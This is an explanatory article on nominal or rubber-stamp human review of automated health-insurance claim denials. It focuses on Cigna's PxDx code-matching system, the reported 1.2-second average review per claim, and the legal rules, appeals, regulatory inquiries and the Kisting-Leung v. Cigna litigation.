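# Rubber-stamp review of algorithmic denials in health insurance and benefits claims

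## How health insurers are supposed to review a denial

In a rubber-stamp review, or nominal review, a person formally makes a decision but lacks the time, information or freedom to decide otherwise. This has become an issue in American health insurance because insurers use software to pick out claims for denial, while the law often requires a doctor to make the final decision. Government benefit agencies have similar arrangements, with an official in the doctor's place.

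The dispute centers on two systems. The insurer Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system flags claims whose diagnosis is not on the approved list for the procedure. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) summarizes reporting by the news organization ProPublica that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. The other system, nH Predict, is made by UnitedHealth Group's naviHealth and predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients have sued over its alleged role in ending their coverage. Both companies reject the accusations.

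### The path of a claim

When a patient has a blood test, for example, the doctor's office bills the insurer. *How a medical claim is processed* (Southwell, 2026), published by Cigna's newsroom, describes how Cigna then handles the claim. The claim is short and gives the care in medical codes, the date and the price. Southwell doesn't list the doctor's notes among its contents. Cigna checks that the required fields are complete and that the patient has coverage. It then checks whether the plan pays for the service and whether the service needed special approval, looks for billing errors, and calculates the price under its contract with the doctor. After that, it either pays the claim or "pends" it, which means holding it until the doctor sends more information.

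Most claims pass through these steps automatically and are paid. When something is missing, or the care is complex, a claims specialist takes over. Specialists are trained in coding and plan rules, and they mostly fix problems, for example by contacting the doctor's office. If the plan's policies require a clinical check, as they may for a transplant, the specialist sends the claim to a registered nurse, a medical director or both. A medical director is a doctor the insurer employs to decide medical-necessity questions.

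Nurses and medical directors have different powers. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do this kind of work, models how an insurer reviews a request for care the patient has not yet received. The nurse can approve the request, hold it for more information or pass it to a physician. The physician takes the cases the nurse cannot approve, and may phone the requesting doctor before deciding, which the industry calls a peer-to-peer call.

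ProPublica describes a similar sequence for ordinary claims, in which someone enters the claim, a nurse screens it and a medical director reviews it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars. For a cheap test, paying the bill cost Cigna less than refusing it. An insurer that wants to save money by denying small claims therefore has a reason to shorten the human part of the process.

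Rubber-stamp review isn't a problem for approvals, because software can issue them without a person. Some newer tools cannot recommend denial at all. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes one that either recommends approval or sends the case to a person.

### Before, during and after care

An insurer can decide whether to cover care before, during, or after it is given. Prior authorization is approval that the insurer requires before care. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, uses the term "concurrent review" for a review that takes place during care and can end that care. Post-service claim review is the decision on whether to pay for care the patient has already had. KFF notes that people often call any of these "utilization review" when medical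 necessity is at issue.

For employer health plans, eCFR's *Claims procedure*, the government's online text of the federal claims rule, sets different deadlines for each.

| Type of review | First decision | Decision on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 15 days, or 72 hours if urgent | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Ending approved care in progress | Notice early enough for the patient to appeal first | Before the care is cut |
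| Post-service claim review | 30 days | 60 days |

The plan can usually extend the 15-day or 30-day limit for a first decision once, by 15 days. The 30-day and 60-day limits on appeals apply to plans with one level of appeal, and plans with two levels get half as long for each.

These deadlines limit how long the patient waits, but none of them sets a minimum handle time (the time a reviewer spends, or is expected to spend, on one case). A plan that takes 29 days to answer a claim has met the deadline even if its doctor looked at the claim for only a few seconds.

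The effect of a hasty denial on the patient depends on when it comes. Before treatment, it can delay or prevent care. After treatment, the dispute is over money, and the patient may not be the one who loses it. Cigna defends PxDx, which works only on claims for care already given, by saying that the system denies nobody care and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for what it refuses to pay. A denial is probably hardest on the patient when it comes during treatment. Someone in a nursing home whose coverage stops has to leave, find the money to stay or win an appeal quickly.

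### Medical necessity and administrative denials

Medical necessity is the test of whether care is clinically justified and therefore covered by the plan. An adverse determination is a formal decision to deny, reduce or end coverage, though legal definitions vary. The model law from NCOIL (2025), a national body of state legislators who work on insurance, applies the term to requests made before care. The law's grounds for an adverse determination include medical necessity, the setting, the level of care and whether the treatment is experimental. The level of care matters a good deal after a hospital stay, when insurer and patient may agree that the patient needs help but disagree about whether it must come from a nursing facility.

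Other denials are administrative, such as when the patient had no coverage on the date of care, the plan excludes the service, or the bill has an invalid code. A clerk or a computer can settle these by checking the contract and enrollment records. Deciding medical necessity, however, requires applying a general standard to one person's condition. In a memo, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, told the program's private plans to base these decisions on the individual's circumstances, including medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. Reading those takes clinical training, which is the main reason that rules on who may deny care single out medical necessity denials. KFF notes that state laws on AI in utilization review often leave out administrative denials.

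The line between administrative and clinical denials is not always clear. A mismatch between a procedure code and a diagnosis code looks clerical, and Cigna says that Medicare denies such claims administratively. But Cigna checks the codes against a list of the diagnoses that make each procedure medically necessary, so a denial based on the list is a clinical judgment made in advance for everyone with the same pair of codes. Cigna's process sends the mismatches to medical directors. A large part of the PxDx dispute is about whether those doctors have to look beyond the codes.

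### Types of coverage and their regulators

Who has to review a denial depends on the patient's type of coverage. Most private employer plans come under ERISA, the 1974 federal law that governs employee benefits and limits state-law claims against benefit plans. The US Department of Labor oversees how these plans handle claims. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, according to KFF. In a self-insured plan, the employer pays the medical bills and typically hires a company such as Cigna to process them. State insurance law mostly does not apply to self-insured plans.

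The federal claims rule, as published in the eCFR, requires a health plan to consult a health professional with suitable training only when a patient appeals. At the first denial, a plan that rejects a claim on medical grounds must explain the clinical judgment or offer to explain it free of charge. Any duty a self-insured plan has to provide a doctor's review at that stage must come from elsewhere, such as the plan's own terms. The Labor Department has still acted against bulk denials. KFF describes a case in which the department alleged that a large claims administrator had denied claims automatically, without judging medical necessity in each one. The case ended in a settlement that included a fund for the patients.

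State insurance departments regulate policies that individuals buy and those that employers buy from an insurer. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 used the ERISA rules as the basis for a federal minimum standard for claims and appeals, and extended it across private coverage. States can set stricter rules. Illinois lets only a "clinical peer" deny care as medically unnecessary, and a growing number of states have passed similar laws with AI in mind.

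Medicare Advantage consists of private health plans that the US government pays to cover people entitled to Medicare, who are mostly over 65. CMS regulates these plans. The rule that FindLaw reproduces explicitly requires a physician or other appropriate health professional who knows Medicare's coverage criteria to review a first medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it. The rule also treats cutting short an already authorized course of treatment as a separate determination. This matters for nH Predict because the disputed decisions are often about when to stop paying for care.

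States and CMS share responsibility for Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, and many states pay private companies to run it. KFF reports that federal rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny a service at these companies, but that the rules do not directly address automation.

### Appeals

A patient who disagrees with a denial normally starts with an internal appeal, which the plan decides. Members of employer health plans have at least 180 days to file one. Under the federal rule in the eCFR, the person deciding the appeal cannot be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate. They also may not defer to the first decision. Any health professional the plan consults must also be new to the case. The patient can add records that the first reviewer did not have. A plan may require up to two appeals before the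 patient can sue.

The next step is external review, in which someone independent of the plan decides. According to KFF, the Affordable Care Act extended this option to everyone with private coverage. The model law from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, sets out a standard procedure for states to use. Medicare Advantage appeals have more stages under the Code of Federal Regulations, starting with reconsideration by the plan and then moving to an independent review entity, an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally the courts.

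An appeal is supposed to supply much of what a rubber-stamp review leaves out: a new reviewer, a more complete file and, for clinical questions, a suitable specialist. Patients who don't appeal get only the first review. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that few patients appeal, in part because the letters are hard to understand.

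### Three tests for a nominal review

A reviewer's signature shows little more than that a person took part in the decision. Mello and colleagues use the phrase "toothless human-in-the-loop" for reviews that satisfy a legal requirement without being thorough. To tell such a review from a real one, it helps to ask whether the reviewer has enough time, sees the relevant information, and can disagree without penalty.

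The time a review needs depends on the question. Confirming that two codes do not match takes a moment, while deciding whether a stroke patient can safely go home may require a long read through therapy notes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human control over individual decisions tends to turn into rubber-stamping when reviewers have too many cases.

Access to the file is only part of the second test, because software can shape what the reviewer notices in it. Mello and colleagues worry that when a tool gathers and summarizes the evidence, the reviewer may start with a fixed idea of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex cases without an AI-curated summary that recommends denial.

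The third test covers both reviewers' formal authority and what happens to them when they use it. A medical director may be authorized to overrule the software but still expect a bad performance review for doing so often. The federal claims rule in eCFR bars disability plans from basing hiring, pay, promotion or firing on how likely a person is to support denials. The claims rules under the Affordable Care Act place nearly the same ban on health insurers and employer health plans, except for some plans that predate the act.

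These tests are for sorting evidence, and American insurance law does not adopt them as a set. Privacy regulators have written similar tests. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* summarizes draft European guidance under which a company cannot escape the limits on automated decisions by having employees rubber-stamp the output; the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change it. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes a California privacy regulation that calls for a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

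A reviewer could pass all three tests and still sign without reading. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports a stricter standard from earlier research, which adds self-control and "fitting intentions" to knowledge and power. Self-control and intentions are hard to establish from outside, but there are records of reviewers' time, screen designs and performance targets. A denial can be correct even if its review fails a test, because a doctor who spends two seconds on a claim may reach the same answer as one who spends an hour. Evidence about how reviewers work therefore has to be kept separate from evidence about how often they err.

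### Rules, predictions and language models

These cases involve different kinds of software. A fixed-rule system applies instructions that people wrote, such as a list of diagnoses for which a plan will pay for a given test. The same claim always gets the same result, and anyone with the list can check it. A predictive model estimates something unknown from patterns in past cases, such as how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility. Its output is harder to contest because, as Mello and colleagues observe, it is hard to tell from such models what drives a particular approval or denial. Language models, which came later, process and generate text, so an insurer can use one to summarize a medical record or draft a denial letter.

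The companies dispute these labels. Cigna says that PxDx matches codes and "does not involve algorithms, artificial intelligence, or machine learning". If that description is accurate, PxDx is a fixed-rule system and does not use machine learning. The claim that it involves no algorithms is harder to accept, because one definition that KFF quotes covers any "procedure or set of rules" applied to a dataset for some purpose, and matching codes against a list is such a procedure. Cigna is presumably using the word more narrowly.

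naviHealth's defense is about what nH Predict does in the process. In a statement reported by The Hospitalist, a spokesperson said the company did not use the model to make coverage determinations. That could be true even if the prediction strongly influenced the people who did make them, which is why the second and third tests matter so much in that case.

Whether a system is labeled AI may make little difference to patients. Elizabeth Edwards, an attorney at the National Health Law Program, told Bloomberg Government that much of the harm comes from "very simple algorithms or rules-based engines" that some definitions of AI would leave out. The label can matter more in court. The Illinois law bars insurers from relying solely on an "algorithmic automated process" to deny care as medically unnecessary. That wording seems broad enough to cover a code-matching system, which a statute that mentions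 only artificial intelligence might not cover.

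## Cigna's PxDx system and the 1.2-second denial

PxDx uses a list of the diagnosis codes that Cigna accepts as a medical reason to pay for each of about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. In a July press release, Cigna (2023) named dermabrasion, chemical peels and vitamin D screenings as examples. Vitamin D tests have more than 200 accepted diagnoses, according to Cigna's website, and the codes follow coverage policies that the company posts publicly.

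### From the bill to the denial letter

When a bill arrives after treatment, software checks whether its diagnosis code is on the list for its procedure code. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. Cigna says it pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx this way, and stresses that the software is not AI.

Cigna told state examiners that it sends the mismatches to medical directors within two business days, according to the Delaware Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025). Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records at this point. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender. The directors rejected the claims in batches, with an electronic signature.

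Cigna then sends the patient a letter, signed by a medical director, saying that it will not pay because the service was not medically necessary. Some of the letters mention PxDx. In a motion to dismiss a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2024) pointed out that two of them had received letters indicating that PxDx had reviewed their claims. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed for the patients, alleges that Cigna routinely failed to disclose PxDx's role.

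The treating doctor can resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code, and Cigna says it then pays automatically. This easily fixes a coding error, such as a vague code where a more specific one would have matched. A patient whose actual diagnosis is not on the list has to appeal instead.

### Alan Muney and the origins of PxDx

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, had spent decades advising insurers and private equity firms on how to save money on health plans. In 2010 he was managing health insurance for companies owned by the private equity firm Blackstone, and Cigna brought him in to look for its own savings. In its court filing, Cigna describes him as its former chief medical officer, who helped develop PxDx.

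Cigna was paying small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Muney told ProPublica that he had already solved this problem as an executive at UnitedHealthcare, where his group built a similar system that let doctors deny claims quickly and in bulk. UnitedHealthcare told ProPublica that its technology makes "fast, efficient and streamlined coverage decisions" in compliance with the law, but did not directly address whether it uses a system like Cigna's. The published evidence that UnitedHealthcare had such a system is Muney's account. Insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems had existed in various forms across the industry.

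At Cigna, Muney's team drew up the list of procedures and accepted diagnoses. Some executives wondered whether such fast denials were lawful. One former executive, who helped conceive the program and spoke anonymously, said they thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone". They sent the idea to the legal department, which said it was OK.

Muney defended the system to ProPublica, saying that its purpose was to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and that it cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. Cigna now quotes this explanation in court. But Muney also said that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He said that making doctors check each rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more of them.

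That seems to conflict with Cigna's website, which says that medical directors review claims with mismatched codes and are available to discuss them with the treating doctor. When ProPublica asked whether PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called the description "incorrect" and repeatedly declined to give details.

The disagreement may partly be about whether a code mismatch is an administrative or a clinical matter. Cigna's court filing leans toward the administrative view, presenting PxDx as a check on whether the patient's plan covers the treatment. But the denial letters cite a lack of medical necessity, and Clarkson Law Firm alleges that Cigna's own policies say a medical director will decide medical necessity. Cigna's comparison with Medicare has the same problem. ProPublica reports that the automatic system in Medicare and Medicaid blocks claims with wrong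 codes but does not reject payment on medical grounds.

### The 1.2-second average

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published their joint investigation on March 25, 2023, based on internal Cigna records and interviews with former employees, several of them anonymous. ProPublica reported that over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. A second handled more than 80,000 in the same period, and a third denied more than 63,000 in two months early that year. If all these figures cover the same two months, three doctors signed nearly nine in ten of the denials.

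At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. One doctor working full time could finish two months of the company's denials in two and a half weeks. The doctor with 121,000 denials would have needed about 40 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 72 full-time doctors for the two months. Muney was evidently right that individual review would have required a much larger staff.

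The 1.2-second average could hide a few careful reviews among many quick ones, but the doctors spent too little time in total for many of those. If they had spent all 100 hours on 1% of the claims and approved the other denials without looking at them, each claim in that 1% would have received two minutes.

The original article attributes the average to company documents, and a follow-up article by ProPublica cites internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Neither article explains how the average was calculated. Cigna's spreadsheets may have listed an average time per case, or the reporters may have divided total time by the number of cases. It is also unclear whether the time includes opening a batch and looking through it before signing.

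The count of denials also needs interpretation. ProPublica describes a spreadsheet that lists the number of cases each medical director handled, in a column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that these cases were all denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

A doctor who used to work for Cigna told ProPublica that signing a batch of 50 denials took only ten seconds. That is 0.2 seconds per claim, six times as fast as the 1.2-second average. Both figures could be right if the average includes time between batches, or if some doctors worked more slowly. The ten-second figure is one person's recollection and was probably not meant as a measurement, but it supports the more important point that doctors were approving denials in batches without reading individual claims.

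In its later statements, Cigna has not directly disputed the 1.2 seconds or the 300,000 denials. After publication, it gave ProPublica four examples of what it considered mischaracterizations or omissions. It objected that the story treated refusals to pay as denials of care and that it said doctors had incentives to deny. ProPublica replied that the story said neither. Cigna also complained that the story gave the impression that the company had used denials to add billions to its profits and that PxDx applied to every claim. ProPublica answered that the billions came from a quotation from PxDx's developer and that the story explicitly said not all claims went through the system. Cigna's website calls the story "riddled with factual errors" but does not mention either figure.

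Cigna's statistics are compatible with ProPublica's. If 94% of the claims in PxDx were paid automatically and the other 6% amounted to 300,000 in two months, then about 5 million claims went through the system in that period. That seems possible for a company that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. Cigna also says that PxDx denials are less than 1% of all its claims. These percentages help show how large PxDx was and what share of claims the software sent to doctors, but they don't show what the doctors did with those claims.

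### Why bulk denial saves money

A 2014 corporate presentation described by ProPublica shows how Cigna decided whether to add one procedure, autonomic nervous system testing, to the list. The testing takes about an hour, checks functions such as heart rate, sweating and balance, and can help reveal nerve damage from diabetes or autoimmune diseases. Cigna was then paying every claim for it, a practice the presentation summarized as "Pay for all conditions without review."

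Cigna officials estimated that adding the test to PxDx would lead the company to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been covering. They estimated that this would save roughly $2.4 million a year in medical costs, or about $135 per denied claim, which is less than the few hundred dollars the test costs. Successful resubmissions and appeals might explain the gap, though ProPublica's account of the presentation does not include an explanation. The officials also expected "a negative customer experience" and possibly higher out-of-pocket costs for patients, but Cigna added the test.

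The presentation weakens Cigna's claim that PxDx exists to speed up payment. Cigna was already paying for every nerve test without review, so the change could not have made those payments noticeably faster. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, made the same objection about the system in general: "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't." PxDx may still speed up payment of claims that Cigna would otherwise have held for a manual check.

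The savings also depend on how many patients appeal. In another internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

The table below uses illustrative round numbers, not Cigna's figures. It assumes 1,000 claims of $200 each whose codes do not match, and a cost of $200 for each full manual review. A doctor paid $150 an hour signs all 1,000 denials in bulk at 1.2 seconds each, which takes 20 minutes and costs $50. Five percent of patients appeal, each appeal gets a full review, and every appeal succeeds.

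| Insurer's choice | Cost of reviews | Claims paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Review every claim by hand and deny them all | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Deny in bulk and lose all 50 appeals | $10,050 | $10,000 | $20,050 |

In this example, manual review saves nothing even if every claim deserves to be denied, and it loses money if any deserve payment. Bulk denial saves almost $180,000 even though the insurer loses every appeal. If doctors resubmitted half of the claims with accepted codes, the insurer would pay out another $100,000, reducing its savings to about $80,000.

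In this example, an insurer keeps the $200 from a wrong denial just as it does from a correct one, unless someone appeals or resubmits the claim, so it has little financial reason to find its own mistakes. Howrigon suggested that, from an insurer's point of view, it made sense to "deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal". PxDx paid most of the claims it checked, but the same incentive applies to the ones it flagged.

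Who gets the savings is also disputed. Cigna says that they go to its clients and "not Cigna's bottom line", and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. This is plausible when the client is a self-insured employer, which pays the medical bills itself. It is less plausible when Cigna is the insurer, and Clarkson Law Firm alleges that Cigna funds the plans of five of the six patients in its lawsuit. Quick reviews also save doctors' time, which Cigna may pay for no matter who pays the claim.

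Muney was certain that PxDx had helped Cigna's profits and said it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars", but he gave no calculation. ProPublica reported in May 2023 that Cigna had provided no evidence of how much it saved or passed on.

### Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test

Nick van Terheyden, a 58-year-old doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, which can lead to osteoporosis if untreated, and ordered a blood test in the fall of 2021. The test confirmed the deficiency. Early in 2022, Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, wrote that it would not pay the $350 bill because the test was not medically necessary. The medical director who signed the letter was the one who had issued 121,000 denials in two months, according to ProPublica.

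Van Terheyden appealed. In April, a different Cigna doctor looked at the case and upheld the denial because the records "did not show you had a previously documented Vitamin D deficiency". This is a strange reason to refuse a test meant to detect a deficiency. It does not seem to have been one reviewer's mistake, because a Cigna spokesperson later gave Healthcare Finance News a similar explanation, saying the test was not medically necessary unless a patient had a specific diagnosis and was "exhibiting seriously low levels".

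The policy behind the rule is reasonable. Cigna cites research by the American Board of Internal Medicine for its position that vitamin D tests do not improve or change treatment recommendations for patients without an accepted diagnosis. An insurer that wants to discourage routine screening needs a way to tell it apart from tests ordered because of symptoms. Requiring an existing deficiency does this poorly, because it rules out first-time testing of people who are ill.

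Van Terheyden then took the case to external review. In late June, seven months after the test, a doctor working for the review company MCMC read his medical record and found that the test was "medically necessary and appropriate". The doctor noted that the test had confirmed the deficiency and that van Terheyden was at risk of bone fracture without supplements. Cigna eventually paid for the test.

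On the first appeal, a Cigna doctor considered the case individually and still reached the same answer as the software. A slower first review might therefore have changed nothing if the reviewer had applied the same narrow criteria, which complicates critics' use of the case as an example of what goes wrong when nobody reads the file. An outside doctor made the difference by being willing to judge whether the test made sense for this patient. The outcome is weak evidence of how often PxDx denials are wrong, because van Terheyden was a physician and unusually persistent.

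Van Terheyden did get his test, which is consistent with Cigna's defense that PxDx does not deny anyone care, but he also got a $350 bill. Cigna's rule against billing by in-network providers does not protect patients who go outside the network, and it works only if providers follow it. Cigna's claim that most people pay nothing extra could still be correct, but the company has not given a figure, and its officials had listed higher costs for patients as a possible effect of the nerve-test change in 2014.

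### What came of the official inquiries

State regulators had come across PxDx before the news reports. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Report of CIGNA Health Management, Inc* (2022) covers an examination of 182 files from late 2020. The examiners saw letters they call "PXDX-15 determination letters". Their only recommendation about these letters was that Cigna move a paragraph containing a web link so that it would not confuse readers. Cigna paid an $8,500 fine for late decisions and faulty notices elsewhere in the sample. The report does not discuss how long doctors spent on PxDx claims or what they looked at.

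The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that if medical directors were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software", they would have difficulty complying with a state law that requires them to be objective and flexible. This was a comment on a reporter's description of PxDx, not a finding against Cigna. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said the practice warranted at least an investigation. California's rules require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim.

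On May 16, 2023, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce wrote to Cigna requesting documents, according to The Capitol Forum's *Congressional Committee, Regulators Question Cigna System that Lets Its Doctors Deny Claims* (2023). The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, asked for every memo analyzing whether PxDx was legal, the number of claims denied through it, the number denied by each medical director, and details of how often patients appealed and won.

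Rodgers's letter cited figures from Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, whose members appealed about one in five denials of prior authorization and won about 80% of those appeals. She argued that if Cigna's commercial plans were at all similar, PxDx was making people pay for care that their insurance should have covered. That similarity is doubtful, because prior authorization concerns care that patients have not yet had and often involves more complicated services than a blood test. The PxDx appeal records she requested would have been much better evidence.

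ProPublica reported that other officials promised to look into the matter. Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, said he and other state regulators were searching their consumer complaints for signs of automatic denials. California's insurance department said it was looking closely at how insurers handle claims, and Delaware's said the article would "likely warrant a closer look". An unnamed senior official at the US Department of Labor called the practice "very concerning". The two organizations that accredit health insurers, the Utilization Review Accreditation Commission and the National Committee for Quality Assurance, opened investigations.

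Delaware did follow up on PxDx, as part of a broad examination of Cigna that grew out of an earlier one on mental health coverage. PxDx takes up about a page of the 2025 report. When examiners asked how long medical directors spent on PxDx cases, Cigna could not provide an average, according to the Delaware Department of Insurance. That is surprising if, as ProPublica reported, the company sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases. The report is not entirely clear about what Cigna provided, though, because an earlier sentence lists the reviewers' time among the things it did provide.

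The examiners also reviewed Cigna's PxDx policies and 19 appeals against PxDx denials. They cited the company for acknowledging six appeals late and deciding six late. The report does not give the number of appeals that succeeded. The examiners cited no violation in how doctors had made the original decisions. Delaware's examination reports generally mention only violations, so the absence of one suggests that the examiners found no breach of the state laws they were checking, but it isn't evidence that the doctors had read the claims.

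Cigna told the Delaware examiners that it had stopped using PxDx in December 2023 and had not replaced it with another automated system for Delaware policies. It is unclear whether Cigna stopped using it everywhere. In August 2024, Cigna's lawyers in the California lawsuit still described PxDx in the present tense, as "one way that Cigna checks incoming claims". A federal judge later ruled partly for Cigna in that case but let the patients amend their complaint, as Hilton reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

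## The lawsuits over PxDx

Patients filed the California lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in federal court on July 24, 2023. It is a proposed class action, in which a few named patients sue for themselves and ask to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. Their first three complaints relied on state law. After Cigna objected that ERISA overrides such claims, the patients kept one state-law claim and added two under ERISA. Much of the complaint repeats what Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*.

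Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, filed on March 31, 2025. On such a motion, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Drozd therefore made no finding on whether Cigna's doctors had denied claims without reading them or had spent 1.2 seconds on each. The only factual question he settled on evidence was whether PxDx had handled three of the patients' claims.

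### A flawed process and a wrong result

Whether a health plan owes a patient money depends on what the plan covers, not on how carefully a doctor reviewed the claim. If a Cigna doctor signs a denial for a vitamin D test without looking at it, the process is bad, but the plan owes the patient nothing if it excludes the test. A patient wrongly denied coverage because a doctor misread the plan is owed money, even if the doctor studied the file for an hour.

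ERISA deals with these two complaints in separate provisions. One lets a plan member sue for benefits due under the plan's terms. The other lets a member ask a court to stop a practice that violates ERISA or the plan, or to grant other "appropriate equitable relief". The patients used the second to accuse Cigna of breaching its fiduciary duty, the legal duty to run a plan according to its terms and in its members' interests.

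| Claim | What the patients have to show | Main remedy | Who could continue after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid benefits (ERISA) | The plan covered the care | Payment of the denied claim | Nobody |
| Breach of fiduciary duty (ERISA) | Cigna's way of deciding claims violated ERISA or the plan | An order to change the process | Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch, Abdulhussein Abbas |
| Unfair competition (California) | Cigna's way of deciding claims violated a state law | An order to change the process, and restitution | Dababneh, Abbas |

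Cigna argued that the fiduciary claim duplicated the benefits claim. Drozd disagreed, relying on *Hill v. Blue Cross*, a 2005 appeals court decision about an insurer's handling of emergency claims. In that case, paying one patient's bill would have left the insurer free to use the same method on everyone else, so changing the method required an injunction.

The patients also want Cigna to give up money it gained from PxDx. Drozd did not decide whether the fiduciary claim allows that, because a valid request for an injunction was enough for the claim to proceed. The question could become important if Cigna stopped using PxDx everywhere in 2023, not just in Delaware, because an injunction would then accomplish little.

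### Proving that PxDx was used

To have standing, a plaintiff needs an injury that can be traced to the conduct they are suing over. Cigna argued that Suzanne Kisting-Leung, Christina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow lacked standing because PxDx had not handled their claims. In its motion, Cigna said that Kisting-Leung's plan did not cover the service behind her two ultrasound claims. It said it had closed Thornhill's claim for genetic testing because it never received the medical records it requested, and that PxDx did not apply to Bredlow's claim for fertility treatment.

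Cigna backed this up with a sworn statement from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers. Kessel said that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that there were no such letters for these three patients' claims. The patients' lawyers objected that she had hedged elsewhere in the statement with words such as "typically", but they offered no evidence of their own. Drozd concluded that there was no genuine dispute on the point and dismissed the three patients' fiduciary and state-law claims. The patients still had standing to seek unpaid benefits, since a wrongful denial harms a patient however the insurer reached it.

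The patients had alleged that Cigna routinely concealed PxDx's role. If so, a missing letter would prove little. But the court ruled before the two sides had exchanged documents, and Cigna held most of the records that could have tested Kessel's account. Patients challenging a nominal review have to show that it happened, which is difficult because usually only the insurer knows.

Drozd dismissed Rentsch's benefits and unfair-competition claims as too late. Cigna had refused to pay for spinal injections for Rentsch's pinched nerve, and at least one denial letter, from 2016, mentioned PxDx. His plan gave him three years to sue for benefits, and California's unfair-competition law gave him four. Rentsch said he learned what PxDx was only from the 2023 article, but Drozd held that the letter had given him enough notice. His fiduciary claim survived because ERISA's three-year limit for such claims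 starts when a plaintiff has "actual knowledge" of the violation, and seeing a system's name in a letter does not necessarily provide that knowledge. Cigna can raise the time limit again once there is evidence about what Rentsch knew.

### Why the benefits claims failed

A patient suing for benefits has to identify the part of the plan that entitles them to payment. Kisting-Leung came closest, quoting a Cigna coverage policy that treats the type of ultrasound she had as medically necessary for investigating suspected pelvic disease. Drozd held that the policy was not enough, because it is a guideline Cigna uses to decide claims and may not match the terms of her plan.

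Cigna relies on its coverage policies to refuse payment, but under this ruling a patient cannot establish a right to payment just by quoting one. The other patients disputed Cigna's reasons for denying their claims but did not cite plan terms that covered the particular services. Their general allegation that Cigna had to pay for "covered health services" and medically necessary expenses did not help them.

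Drozd dismissed this claim for all six patients but let them try again. The judge did not decide that any of the denials was correct. He also did not address Cigna's separate argument that Dababneh and Rentsch should have appealed within their plans before suing. The patients had answered in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Cigna's violations of ERISA's claims procedures excused them from appealing, and that appealing would have been futile anyway.

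A court can sometimes take a middle course and order a plan to reprocess a claim, meaning to decide it again under the proper standard. The patient need only show that the plan used the wrong standard and that they might be entitled to benefits under the right one. This remedy seems well suited to people who say that nobody properly reviewed their claims, but Drozd noted in a footnote that the patients had not asked for it.

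### "Pushes the button"

Cigna responded to the fiduciary claim by arguing that medical directors do decide PxDx claims, and pointed out that the complaint itself describes doctors using the system to deny claims in batches. It also argued that no plan term forbids a code-matching system or requires a particular method of review. Under several of the plans, the way of judging medical necessity depends on the kind of care. Cigna also said there was no breach because no patient had shown that the plan covered the care in question, and an administrator does nothing wrong by refusing to pay for uncovered care.

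The patients relied on a different part of the plans, which says that determinations of medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director". The district court had to decide whether Cigna's process, as the complaint described it, fit those words. Courts often defer to a plan administrator's interpretation if the plan gives the administrator discretion. Drozd did not decide whether Cigna was entitled to that deference, because its interpretation failed even with it. In the judge's view, Cigna read the provision to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language.

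Cigna, however, says its doctors review the claims. Drozd used the button to summarize what Cigna's argument would mean if the complaint is accurate, which the patients still have to prove. The ruling is still legally significant because, under it, having a doctor perform the last step does not by itself satisfy a promise that a doctor will make the decision.

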